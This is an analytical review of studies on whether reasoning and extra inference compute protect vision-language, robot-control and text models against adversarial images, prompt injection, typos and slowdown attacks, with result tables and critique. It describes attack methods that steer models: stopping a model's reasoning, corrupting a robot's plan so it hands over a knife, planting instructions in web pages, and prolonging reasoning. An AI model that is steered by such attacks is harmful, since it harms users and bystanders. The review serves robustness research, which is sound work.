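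The answer attack is designed only to make the model choose a wrong option. The rationale attack adds the goal of making the model's rationale differ from the one it wrote for the original image. The stop-reasoning attack is designed to make the model give a wrong answer without writing a rationale, even though it was prompted to reason.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are for models that received the CoT prompt.

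| Model | Questions | Direct, no attack | Direct, answer attack | CoT, rationale attack | CoT, answer attack | CoT, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | A-OKVQA | 61.38 | 0.76 | 29.06 | 16.06 | 2.87 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | ScienceQA | 66.28 | 1.17 | 44.40 | 31.51 | 11.20 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | A-OKVQA | 42.65 | 1.45 | 36.84 | 17.97 | 10.53 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | ScienceQA | 63.64 | 13.75 | 45.69 | 33.78 | 30.89 |
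| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 34.80 | 3.52 | 10.79 | 11.14 | 4.95 |
| OpenFlamingo | ScienceQA | 34.55 | 3.66 | 28.87 | 34.73 | 20.04 |
| LLaVA | A-OKVQA | 92.21 | 0.74 | 21.88 | 36.22 | 12.02 |
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 83.17 | 1.13 | 49.27 | 56.96 | 22.39 |

Under the answer attack, CoT raised accuracy in every row of the table, by an average of 26.5 points. The largest gain was for LLaVA on ScienceQA, from 1.13% to 56.96%. Wang and colleagues call the added robustness considerable in one place and marginal in others, but "marginal" clearly understates the gain for LLaVA.

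The stop-reasoning attack was the most effective of the three in all eight rows. It reduced the average advantage of CoT over direct answering from 26.5 to 11.1 points. MiniGPT4-7B's accuracy on A-OKVQA fell to 2.87%, close to its 0.76% with direct answering. But LLaVA still had 22.39% accuracy on ScienceQA. On the same benchmark, the stop-reasoning attack lowered the larger MiniGPT4's accuracy by only about three points more than the answer attack did.

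Wang and colleagues suggest that some advantage remained because the CoT prompt differs from the direct one and because the attack sometimes failed to stop the reasoning. MiniGPT4 still reasoned on 5.35% of A-OKVQA images, which is enough to account for its small advantage there. LLaVA would have had to keep reasoning much more often to explain its 22.39%, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. The attack also has to both stop the reasoning and change the answer within the same budget, which may be harder than changing a direct answer.

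Stopping the reasoning helps the attacker less when the goal is one particular wrong answer. In a targeted version of the test on A-OKVQA, the answer attack made MiniGPT4 give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 86.92% of images with direct answering and 61.19% with CoT. The stop-reasoning attack raised the CoT rate only to 62.84%. On ScienceQA, it raised the rate more, from 49.87% to 64.91%.

An operator might respond by forcing the model to reason, for example with budget forcing. Wang and colleagues report that checking whether the output contains reasoning raises too many false alarms, because simple images don't require reasoning, but they give no figures. Even if forced reasoning worked perfectly, the attacker could use the rationale attack instead, which reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 21.88% on A-OKVQA and 49.27% on ScienceQA.

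### How far to trust the comparison

Wang and colleagues attacked only images that the model had answered correctly with CoT. Before the attack, accuracy was therefore 100% with CoT, while with direct answering it was 83.17% for LLaVA on ScienceQA and about 35% for OpenFlamingo. This selection favours CoT in the comparison with direct answering.

Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy before it roughly corrects for the selection of images. On ScienceQA, LLaVA kept about 1.4% of its initial accuracy with direct answering and 57.0% with CoT, so selection explains hardly any of the difference. On A-OKVQA, OpenFlamingo kept 10.1% with direct answering and 11.1% with CoT, so selection explains nearly all of the apparent tripling of its adversarial accuracy in the table, from 3.52% to 11.14%.

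Because of this selection, the results also don't show how accurate the models are on all the questions. Let c be the share of questions that LLaVA answers correctly with CoT before any attack, which the paper does not report. If the answers that were already wrong stay wrong under attack, adversarial accuracy on all of ScienceQA is 0.57c, or about 40% if c is 70%.

On the selected ScienceQA images, CoT made LLaVA more robust to the answer attack in both senses from the opening section. It raised clean accuracy by 16.8 points and accuracy under attack by 55.8, so the attack lowered accuracy by 39.0 points less with CoT than without it. Better recognition of ordinary images cannot explain this smaller drop, especially since the selection exaggerates the gain on clean images. Under the stop-reasoning attack, CoT's accuracy advantage over direct answering shrinks from 55.8 points to 21.3, and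 the reduction in points lost shrinks from 39.0 to 4.4.

The attacks were probably weaker against CoT than against direct answers. To save time, Wang and colleagues computed the gradient using text the model had written earlier, and had the model write new text only every ten steps. They stopped attacking an image once this quick calculation produced a wrong answer, then had the model write a full response to the altered image. If that response was correct, they counted the attack as a failure and did not try again. This shortcut matters little for a direct answer, which is only a few words long, but a newly written rationale can easily differ from the one used in the attack.

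Under the answer attack, MiniGPT4-7B with CoT kept 25.55% accuracy on ScienceQA at a budget of 8/255 but 31.51% at 16/255, which suggests that the attack was far from the best possible. Any perturbation that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one, so a well-optimized attack should never do worse when the budget grows. The rationale attack was weaker than the answer attack on MiniGPT4, perhaps because it rewards any change in the rationale, relevant or not. An attack that pushed the reasoning towards a particular false observation might do better than either.

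*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends running several attacks on each image and counting the most damaging one. Wang and colleagues report each attack separately. Another attack may have succeeded on some images where the stop-reasoning attack failed, so accuracy against an attacker who tries all three could be lower than any figure in the table.

### Ordinary image classification

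Wang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet photographs, asking the model to choose among 4, 8 or 16 classes. The columns mean the same as before, and accuracy with CoT before the attack is again 100% because of how the photographs were selected.

| Classes | Direct, no attack | Direct, answer attack | CoT, rationale attack | CoT, answer attack | CoT, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
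| 4 | 85.34 | 0.00 | 4.71 | 4.19 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 82.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 74.32 | 0.00 | 2.42 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

Here CoT adds between one and four points against the answer attack, so the attacker has little need to stop the reasoning. The four options in the test were English setter, Persian cat, school bus and pineapple, which are easy to tell apart. Such distinct options can weaken an attack that makes an object look like something similar, but they don't protect the model against a white-box attacker who can push the answer towards one of them.

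Wang and colleagues conclude that CoT adds little robustness on simple tasks because the model doesn't need a rationale for them. The form of the rationale may matter too. In their classification examples, the first sentence usually names the animal and the last repeats the name as the answer, so an attack that changes the name in the first sentence also changes the answer. A science question can require several steps, and some may depend on the wording of the question, which the attacker cannot alter. This difference would explain why reasoning helped so much more on ScienceQA, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

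### What the rationale reveals

When the answer attack succeeded against CoT, the rationale usually changed too, although the attack did not target it. The rationale changed in all of the successful attacks on MiniGPT4, 97.89% of those on LLaVA and 84.25% of those on OpenFlamingo. Wang and colleagues argue that the changed rationale helps explain the model's mistake. In one example, a model mistook a panda for a bison and described the picture as a black-and-white photograph of a bison, which they interpret as a sign that the panda's colouring misled the model.

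These percentages do not show that the rationale explains the error. They count any change in the rationale, and Wang and colleagues give no comparable figures for failed attacks or random noise. Three sentences about an image may well change whenever its pixels do. In the remaining 15.75% of OpenFlamingo's cases, the rationale was unchanged but the answer was wrong, so the rationale does not explain the error.

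Wang and colleagues found somewhat better evidence when they examined 100 A-OKVQA images per model. They sorted the changes caused by the rationale attack into key changes, which affect words needed to reach the right answer, and trivial ones. Successful attacks often came with key changes, while the models tended to keep their correct answers when the changes were trivial or absent. The answer and the important facts in the rationale therefore tend to change together, but this doesn't show whether the false statement caused the wrong answer or the corrupted visual tokens caused both.

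One could separate these possibilities by giving the model the false rationale with the original image, and the correct rationale with the attacked image. Wang and colleagues did not do this. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping images, and found that facts the model has already written down can influence its answer more than the image does. A false rationale can therefore cause a wrong answer, but it is not necessarily the cause in any given case. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also reports that reasoning-trained VLMs can reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image, and can describe the image faithfully but still answer wrongly.

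Even an accurate account of the mistake would not tell the user that somebody had tampered with the image, because "a black-and-white photograph of a bison" reads like an ordinary error. A person who compares that description with the picture will notice that something is wrong, but nobody makes the comparison when a system classifies thousands of images.

### Robot-control models

More recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared three of them on simulated tasks such as putting a named object in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT does not reason, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan in words before it acts, and RD-VLA uses extra inference-time compute without producing text, by passing its internal vectors through the same layers twelve times.

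The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, from 600 attempts per cell. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the PGD attack takes ten steps.

| Change to the camera image | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (written plan) | RD-VLA (internal loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Strong random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| One-step attack, ε = 8/255 | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
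| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 35.2 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

The model with a written plan did best under PGD, but the model without reasoning did much better than it under the weaker one-step attack. Testing only the one-step attack would have suggested that written reasoning makes robots easier to fool. RD-VLA's 65.2% isn't comparable with the other figures in its row because Trinh and colleagues computed that perturbation on DeepThinkVLA and transferred it to RD-VLA.

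The results don't show whether the written plan protected DeepThinkVLA, because the three models also differ in size, vision encoder, training and how they produce movements, and there is only one model of each kind. Trinh and colleagues tested the plan's effect more directly by leaving it empty. Under random noise, DeepThinkVLA completed 91.2% of tasks without a plan and 92.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. They did not repeat this test under PGD, where the plan might have mattered.

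The attack on DeepThinkVLA may also have had the same weakness as the answer attack in *Stop Reasoning!*. In the one-step version, Trinh and colleagues held the original plan fixed while computing the perturbation, then let the model write a new plan. Ten-step PGD is also not a very strong attack. When they gave it the extra goal of keeping the robot's movements inconspicuous, the robot's success rate on one group of tasks fell from 68.0% to 48.7%. A second goal should, if anything, make an attack less effective at disrupting the task, so the original attack had evidently missed more damaging perturbations.

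Experimenters can vary the number of passes RD-VLA makes, so they can directly test the effect of inference-time compute. With 4, 8 or 12 passes, it failed every task under PGD, and its movements deviated from normal by almost the same amount. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the model's structure and does not build up with each pass. But the deviation also stayed nearly constant when they doubled ε from 4/255 to 8/255, which suggests that it had already reached its maximum. If so, it could not have shown an effect of extra passes. A test at a much smaller ε would be more informative.

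Trinh and colleagues also tampered with DeepThinkVLA's plan directly. Replacing the object named in the plan with a random one lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 87.0%, while the rate was 95.5% when they shuffled the plan. On average, this model seems to act mostly on the image and the instruction. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that the harm from a corrupted plan was concentrated in LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share a scene but differ in what the robot should do. In these tasks, the robot probably can't tell from the image alone which object to move.

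When a model's actions depend on its plan, an attacker has a new target in the plan. *TRAP* (2026) used a printed pattern in the scene, such as a tablecloth, to change the written reasoning of three robot-control models and thereby their actions. In one example, a robot hands a person a knife instead of an apple, although the user's instruction is unchanged. The paper reports that reasoning strongly influences actions even when it contradicts the instruction. This is hard to reconcile with DeepThinkVLA's small average losses unless models and tasks differ considerably in how much they rely on the plan.

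Trinh and colleagues tried to detect such attacks by comparing the plan with the instruction. This check caught swapped objects almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance once the attacker put the correct object's name back into the plan.

### Images that prolong reasoning

An attacker can also make a model use more computation, for example by making it write too much. Such attacks are older than VLMs that reason. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes work from 2021 on images that make a classifier use more energy, and from 2022 on images that keep a captioning model from ending its caption. *ChronoPatch* (2026) applies the idea to current VLMs, where the attacker sees only the model's final responses. Its altered ImageNet photographs increased response time by 41% to 280%, depending on the model. InternVL3's answers came close to the limit of 1,024 tokens.

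The attacker may not need to compute a perturbation. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed readable text in road scenes, where a robot's camera would see it as a sign. Most text did not slow the models, but the sentences they selected slowed all three VLMs they tested, by a factor of up to 6.96. Printed signs slowed responses by a factor of up to 4.74. For a vehicle that has to decide whether to brake, a correct answer several seconds late may be as bad as a wrong one.

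A token limit caps the delay an attacker can cause, but it can also lower accuracy by cutting off some chains of reasoning before they reach an answer. Qwen3-VL's thinking version already left many of Singal's questions about unaltered photographs without a clear answer, and an image made to prolong its reasoning could raise that number. Budget forcing would at least extract an answer at the limit, but that answer would come from reasoning the attacker had influenced.

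## OpenAI's o1 on adversarial images

Unlike the models in *Stop Reasoning!*, OpenAI's o1 was trained to reason at length. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether attacks on o1 fail more often when it reasons for longer. The success rate of many text attacks fell almost to zero, but the success rate of attacks using perturbed photographs fell only from about 46% to 39% and then levelled off.

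### Longer reasoning against text attacks

Zaremba and colleagues varied compute by requesting different levels of reasoning effort, which is also how OpenAI improves o1's performance on ordinary tasks. They measured the compute the model actually used and plotted attack success against it on a logarithmic scale. They did not train the models on the attacks, and in the text experiments they did not tell the models the type of attack.

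The simplest test gave the model an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The prompt told the model to ignore the block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. It worked better with more examples, but for any fixed number, its success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attack success also tended to zero with longer reasoning in most settings of a browsing test, in which instructions planted in a web page told the model to output a particular word.

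Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break content rules at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so the benefit did not grow steadily with effort.

Zaremba and colleagues describe three kinds of exception and explain each of them:

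- Attack success sometimes rose at first and fell only later. To answer with seven times the correct result, a model has to be able to solve the problem, so a model that barely reasons can't do what the attacker wants.
- Longer reasoning gave little protection when the attacker could rephrase a forbidden request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. They blame the ambiguity of the rules rather than a lack of robustness. That is plausible, but it sets aside some of the most realistic tasks in the study.
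- Attackers could sometimes make a model reason very little or waste its reasoning. The first of these is the text counterpart of the stop-reasoning attack on images.

The third exception also complicates the claim that more reasoning makes a model safer. Raising the requested reasoning effort lowered attack success on average. But at every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long (the top 5% of cases) than when it reasoned for a typical length. Perhaps difficult or confusing inputs cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, as can happen with hard images in fine-grained classification.

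### The image experiment

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on three sets of photographs. The main set was Attack-Bard, the 200 perturbed photographs from the opening section, which Dong, Chen and colleagues published in 2023. Attack-Bard-clean contains the same photographs without the perturbation. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its creators chose because ordinary classifiers get them wrong.

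*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the original test, in which the perturbations made Google's Bard misdescribe 22% of the images. The perturbations also transferred to GPT-4V, for which Zaremba and colleagues report a 45% success rate.

The model had to classify each image, given a prompt with information about the class labels. Any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The paper does not report how many classes the prompt listed, and a short list of random options can make an attack look weak, as the opening section explained.

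Zaremba and colleagues also note that only the image experiments used special prompting to direct the model's reasoning towards robustness, but they do not print the wording. If the prompt was the same at every level of compute, it can't by itself explain a change in results as compute increased. But it may have made the reasoning more useful, so the result does not show how much o1-v would gain from longer reasoning under an ordinary prompt.

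They write that more compute consistently improved robustness on Attack-Bard, and they do not mention a plateau. They present the results as a graph and give no accuracy figures in the text. McDonald and colleagues estimate from the graph that the attack success rate fell from 46% initially to 39% at the highest level of compute shown, with the curve flattening well above zero. These estimates may be slightly off.

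As compute increased, o1-v's adversarial accuracy rose from 54% to 61%, or 14 more images out of 200. Chance could easily produce a difference this large between two separate samples of 200 images, but testing every level of compute on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Accuracy also rose consistently with compute, so the improvement is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

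The plateau is more striking because compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a flat curve means that even doubling the compute brings no improvement. Still, the experiment covered a limited range of compute and only one early reasoning model. Tests of o3 and its successors could show whether later models do better.

The attack was also fairly weak. Dong and colleagues had computed the perturbations on other models more than a year earlier, and Zaremba and colleagues did not adapt them to o1-v or vary their strength. An attacker with access to o1-v's gradients would presumably have succeeded much more often, so the 39% is better read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve at that level of reasoning.

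### Accuracy on the clean images

More compute also made o1-v more accurate on the clean photographs and, usually, on ImageNet-A. At least part of the improvement on attacked images may therefore come from better image recognition overall rather than from resistance to the perturbation.

Separating the two requires knowing how much accuracy rose on the clean images, which Zaremba and colleagues do not state in the text. If it also rose by 7 points there, o1-v would be more robust only in the first sense from the opening section, higher accuracy under attack. Their claim that reasoning improves robustness is therefore secure only in that sense.

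The clean result contrasts with the findings on fine-grained classification, where written reasoning usually made small open models less accurate. Several differences between the studies could explain this. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, the prompt contained the class labels, and most ImageNet classes are easier to tell apart than aircraft variants. The experiment also compared less reasoning with more, without a direct-answering condition, so o1-v could gain from longer reasoning and still be no more accurate than a similar model that answers immediately.

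### An exception without an explanation

None of the three explanations for the text exceptions fits the image curve well. A model doesn't have to solve a problem before it can misclassify a photograph, so the attacker gains nothing from its ability to reason. The task isn't ambiguous in the way a content rule is, because only one label counts as correct for each image. Zaremba and colleagues say in their overview that more compute reduces attack success on unambiguous tasks, and by that standard the image results should have resembled the arithmetic results.

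A harder explanation to rule out is that the model wasted its extra compute by repeatedly describing the same misleading details. Zaremba and colleagues do not suggest this. They treat the image result as consistent with the text results and recommend tests with stronger image attacks. McDonald and colleagues considered the plateau unexplained. They suspected that a model first needs a robust representation of the attacked image, and tested this by hardening the vision encoder.

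### Open models and visible reasoning

OpenAI does not publish o1's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments with full control over the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found OpenAI's description of how it varied compute too brief. In July 2025 they tested 12 open reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on text attacks. They used budget forcing to set the reasoning length between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

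The text results were similar for these smaller models. In a prompt injection test, where the input contains an instruction that the model should ignore, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with the shortest reasoning budget and about 75% with the longest. In a test of whether models keep a secret contained in their prompt, its score rose from around 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, as with o1. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to prompts that explicitly told the model what to ignore or protect. With more tokens, the model had more opportunity to identify and apply that directive.

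All of these figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues instead counted a failure whenever unwanted content appeared in the reasoning itself, the effect reversed. On the prompt injection test, the score of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. They call this an inverse scaling law and give a simple argument for it. If every token carries at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, then over L tokens

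P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The real risk per token is unlikely to stay above a fixed minimum, but even without that assumption, adding to a text can't remove what it already contains. Some of the reversal therefore results from how they count failures.

Its practical importance depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has been leaked even if the final answer omits it. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an injected instruction does little harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning does not always solve the problem, because a model that can use tools while it reasons may act before it answers. In a simulation of such tools, one model's score fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

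The reversal matters more for the robot-control models in the previous section, where the written plan can influence what the robot does, than for a VLM that only names the object in a photograph. That VLM's reasoning contains no secret, and an attacker succeeds only by changing the label.

### Newer text results

Text experiments give less support to the idea that longer reasoning drives attack success to zero. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of reasoning effort. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%.

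Yin and colleagues' result is in the same direction as the results for o1, but the improvement is tiny. One likely reason is that they used attacks adapted to GPT-5.6-Terra, whereas the planted instructions in the browsing test on o1 were fixed. The range of reasoning may also have been narrower, since "low" and "high" are the developer's settings and do not show how many tokens the model wrote.

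Typing errors are a closer parallel to a perturbed image, because they alter the question itself. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with typing errors in 10% of the words. The questions came from four benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, common sense, passage completion and school mathematics. Some errors replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and others swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy over 100 questions from each benchmark. The GPT-4o rows are averages of the separate benchmark scores.

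| Model and way of answering | No errors (%) | Wrong keys (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, direct answering | 77.3 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o, CoT | 87.5 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning on. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes these errors more harmful, probably because the model carries early misreadings through more steps.

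The evidence for this is modest. With 400 questions in total, the 5.7-point difference in accuracy under wrong keys is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce, and the difference under swapped letters is even smaller. The results also vary by benchmark. On questions about everyday physical situations, wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 16 points with reasoning off and only 8 with it on.

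GPT-4o's results show why the two senses of robustness should be kept separate. CoT raised its accuracy under wrong keys by about ten points, mostly through large gains on the mathematics problems. But the errors lowered its accuracy by about five points with or without CoT, so reasoning made the model more accurate without making it less sensitive to that kind of error.

### Why text results do not carry over to pixels

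In most of the text attacks that longer reasoning defeated, the attacker added something to the input but left the problem itself intact, so the model could still solve it. In one case, the attacker added a block of 22 examples suggesting that the answer to every multiplication was 42. In its reasoning chain, o1 identified the pattern, cited the instruction to ignore the block, and calculated 66 × 53 = 3,498 from the unaltered question.

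An adversarial perturbation to a photograph of a goldfinch changes the whole image, and nothing marks which details come from the perturbation and which from the bird. Telling the model to ignore small perturbations doesn't help much, because it never receives the original image. The model can check a multiplication by redoing it from the digits, but it can check a wing bar only against its visual tokens, which the perturbation may have distorted.

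Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, rules for what is allowed must exist, the model must know those rules, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say inference-time compute helps only with the last condition. A perturbation spread over the whole image prevents the model from meeting the first, because it cannot separate the attacker's changes from the original picture.

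Another possible explanation is that pixels are harder to defend simply because an attacker can adjust them gradually by following a gradient, which is not possible with ordinary words. Zaremba and colleagues tested this in text by letting the attacker place arbitrary vectors in the marked block and optimize them with full access to the model, much as a white-box image attack alters visual tokens. A few vectors of unlimited size brought the success rate close to 100%. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, including when they limited the vectors to the typical size of a word's vector. Gradient optimization therefore makes an attack much stronger, but it doesn't by itself make reasoning useless. It may matter more that the arithmetic problem outside the block remained readable.

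A weakness of this comparison is that the attacker optimized the vectors on one set of problems and used them on others, while an image attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph. The vectors could also bypass the reasoning. In one case, o1 correctly worked out that the answer was 259, wrote that it should ignore the block, and then answered 42.

The typing errors fall between the two cases because they damage the question but usually leave enough to reconstruct it. Zhu and colleagues looked at mathematics problems that four open models had solved before the errors were added. When an error changed a number, the models got 77% of the problems wrong, compared with 33% when the errors affected only words. A reader can usually infer a misspelt word from its context but can't recover a changed number from the rest of the problem.

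The same distinction might explain why o1-v's curve falls at all before it flattens. A perturbation computed on other models probably damages some photographs only partly, leaving a visible beak or wing that the model can find with further reasoning. Once the model has corrected those cases, the remaining errors would be on images whose visual tokens clearly indicate the wrong class. Zaremba and colleagues do not report which images changed from wrong to right, but comparing o1-v's reasoning on those images with its reasoning on the ones it continued to misclassify could test this explanation.

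## Reasoning on top of a hardened vision encoder

When longer reasoning stopped helping OpenAI's o1 on perturbed photographs, McDonald and colleagues suspected that the vision encoder was the cause. They tested whether reasoning helps more when adversarial training has hardened the encoder against perturbations. They published the results in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Chain of thought (CoT) raised the hardened models' accuracy by about ten points on both attacked and clean images, but it helped the ordinary models less on attacked images than on clean ones. Most of the protection came from the hardening, however, and the experiment is too small to establish that hardening makes reasoning more useful.

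### The RICH hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues call their explanation the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It predicts that inference-time compute protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked data.

The argument starts from a "security specification", an instruction to resist the attacker's influence. The prompt can state this instruction, or the model can learn it in training, for example by learning to classify images without reacting to small perturbations. Extra compute helps the model follow the instruction, as it helped o1 ignore a marked block of text. But a model can follow an instruction about an image only if it can interpret the image. An ordinary VLM has not been trained on adversarial perturbations, so it may fail to interpret a perturbed image however long it reasons.

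A hardened model was trained on perturbed images and has also learned to follow instructions. It may therefore be able to follow a defensive instruction about a perturbed image, even if its training never combined the two. Combining familiar parts to handle a new case is called compositional generalization.

If this is right, extra compute should help robust models more than fragile ones, which McDonald and colleagues call a rich-get-richer effect. Less robust models should also benefit when the perturbation is smaller, because the attacked images then look more like the models' training data.

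The hypothesis includes no definition of a "component" and no way to measure its distance from the training data. The experiments use the amount of adversarial training and the perturbation budget ε as stand-ins. They can therefore show whether compute helps robust models more, but they provide only indirect evidence about why.

Perhaps reasoning improves recognition by a similar amount whenever the encoder produces a usable representation of the image, and hardening keeps that representation usable under attack. This simpler explanation also predicts that reasoning helps hardened models more than unhardened ones under attack. If it is right, reasoning does nothing to counteract the perturbation.

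### Three versions of LLaVA

The main comparison uses LLaVA-1.5, which has had no adversarial training, and two hardened relatives.

FARE-LLaVA-1.5 replaces LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder with one that Schlarmann and colleagues hardened in 2024. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP's encoder so that an attacked image produces nearly the same vector as the original encoder gave for the clean image:

loss(x) = max ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖², over all x′ within ε of x

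Here x is a clean image, x′ is an attacked version, f₀ is the original encoder and f is the encoder in training. For each image, PGD searches for the x′ whose vector f(x′) is furthest from f₀(x), and training then adjusts f to reduce that distance. The method needs no labels or captions. Since the new vectors stay close to the old ones, the rest of the VLM can use the new encoder without further training. Fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The version in these experiments used ε = 2/255.

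Zeyu Wang and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training at two stages to build Delta2-LLaVA-1.5. They first trained a CLIP model on attacked images and their captions at web scale, then used attacked images again when teaching the full VLM to follow instructions. Both stages used ε = 8/255.

Under white-box attacks at ε = 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 1.0 across two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks, while FARE averaged 20.1 and Delta2 averaged 61.5. FARE is the cleaner comparison with LLaVA-1.5 because only the encoder changed. Delta2 also differs in how the whole VLM was trained, so hardening may not account for every difference in its results.

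### Classification with and without reasoning

McDonald and colleagues tested these models on clean and perturbed versions of the 200 Attack-Bard photographs. They also tested two much larger models without adversarial training, Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to check whether size could replace hardening. There were 30 possible classes for the LLaVA models and 1,000 for the large models. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the reasoning gain in percentage points.

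| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, CoT | Gain, clean | Attacked, direct | Attacked, CoT | Gain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | +12.5 | 38.0 | 44.5 | +6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5 | 71.0 | +9.5 | 56.0 | 65.5 | +9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0 | 72.5 | +10.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | +5.0 | 27.0 | 27.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | +10.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | +5.0 |

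In all three unhardened models, the reasoning gain is between 4.5 and 6 points smaller on attacked images than on clean ones. In the hardened models, the gain is the same on attacked images or slightly larger. Size alone doesn't preserve the gain, since both large models lose about as much of it as LLaVA-1.5 does.

With reasoning, the hardened models are more robust only in the first sense from the opening section, which is higher accuracy under attack. The attack lowers FARE's accuracy by 5.5 points with or without reasoning. Delta2 loses no accuracy when it answers directly, and with CoT it is half a point more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, a difference of one image. Reasoning therefore recovers none of the accuracy that FARE loses, and Delta2 has almost none to recover. These results fit the simpler explanation at least as well as they fit the idea that reasoning helps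 the model resist the perturbation.

Hardening also raises accuracy on attacked images more than reasoning does. With direct answering, replacing LLaVA-1.5 with Delta2 raises it by 24 points, while adding CoT to LLaVA-1.5 raises it by 6.5. Doing both raises it by 35 points, 4.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. With FARE instead of Delta2, the combined gain exceeds the sum by 3 points. The gains in this experiment are therefore mostly additive, although McDonald and colleagues recommend combining the two defences for their "synergistic benefit".

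The attack was also weak against the hardened models because the perturbations were not adapted to FARE or Delta2. FARE lost only 5.5 points on this classification task, whereas white-box attacks with a quarter of the budget cut its average score on the other benchmarks to 20.1. A white-box attack on this task could show whether reasoning still adds ten points when the perturbations target the hardened encoder.

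Some of CoT's gain on clean images could come from the answer format. Both prompts required the number of a label instead of its name. With direct answering, the model had to give that number immediately, while the CoT prompt let it describe the image in detail first. Writing "goldfinch" before searching a numbered list may help a model find the right number, even if it recognised the bird equally well both times. This might also help explain why CoT raised accuracy here but usually lowered it in fine-grained naming. A prompt that asked for the class name and then its number, with no description, would separate this effect from any improvement in recognition.

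### Do the gains really differ?

McDonald and colleagues judged each gain with McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. The test ignores images that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number of images that were wrong with direct answering and right with CoT, and let c be the number that went from right to wrong. If CoT made no difference on average, a changed image would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. A common form of the test computes

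χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the coin is fair.

With CoT, LLaVA-1.5 answered a net 13 more attacked images correctly. McDonald and colleagues report p = 0.042, but not how many answers changed from wrong to right (b) or from right to wrong (c). Working backwards from the formula gives about 41 changed answers, roughly 27 corrected and 14 made wrong. The evidence would have been far stronger if CoT had corrected 13 answers and made none wrong.

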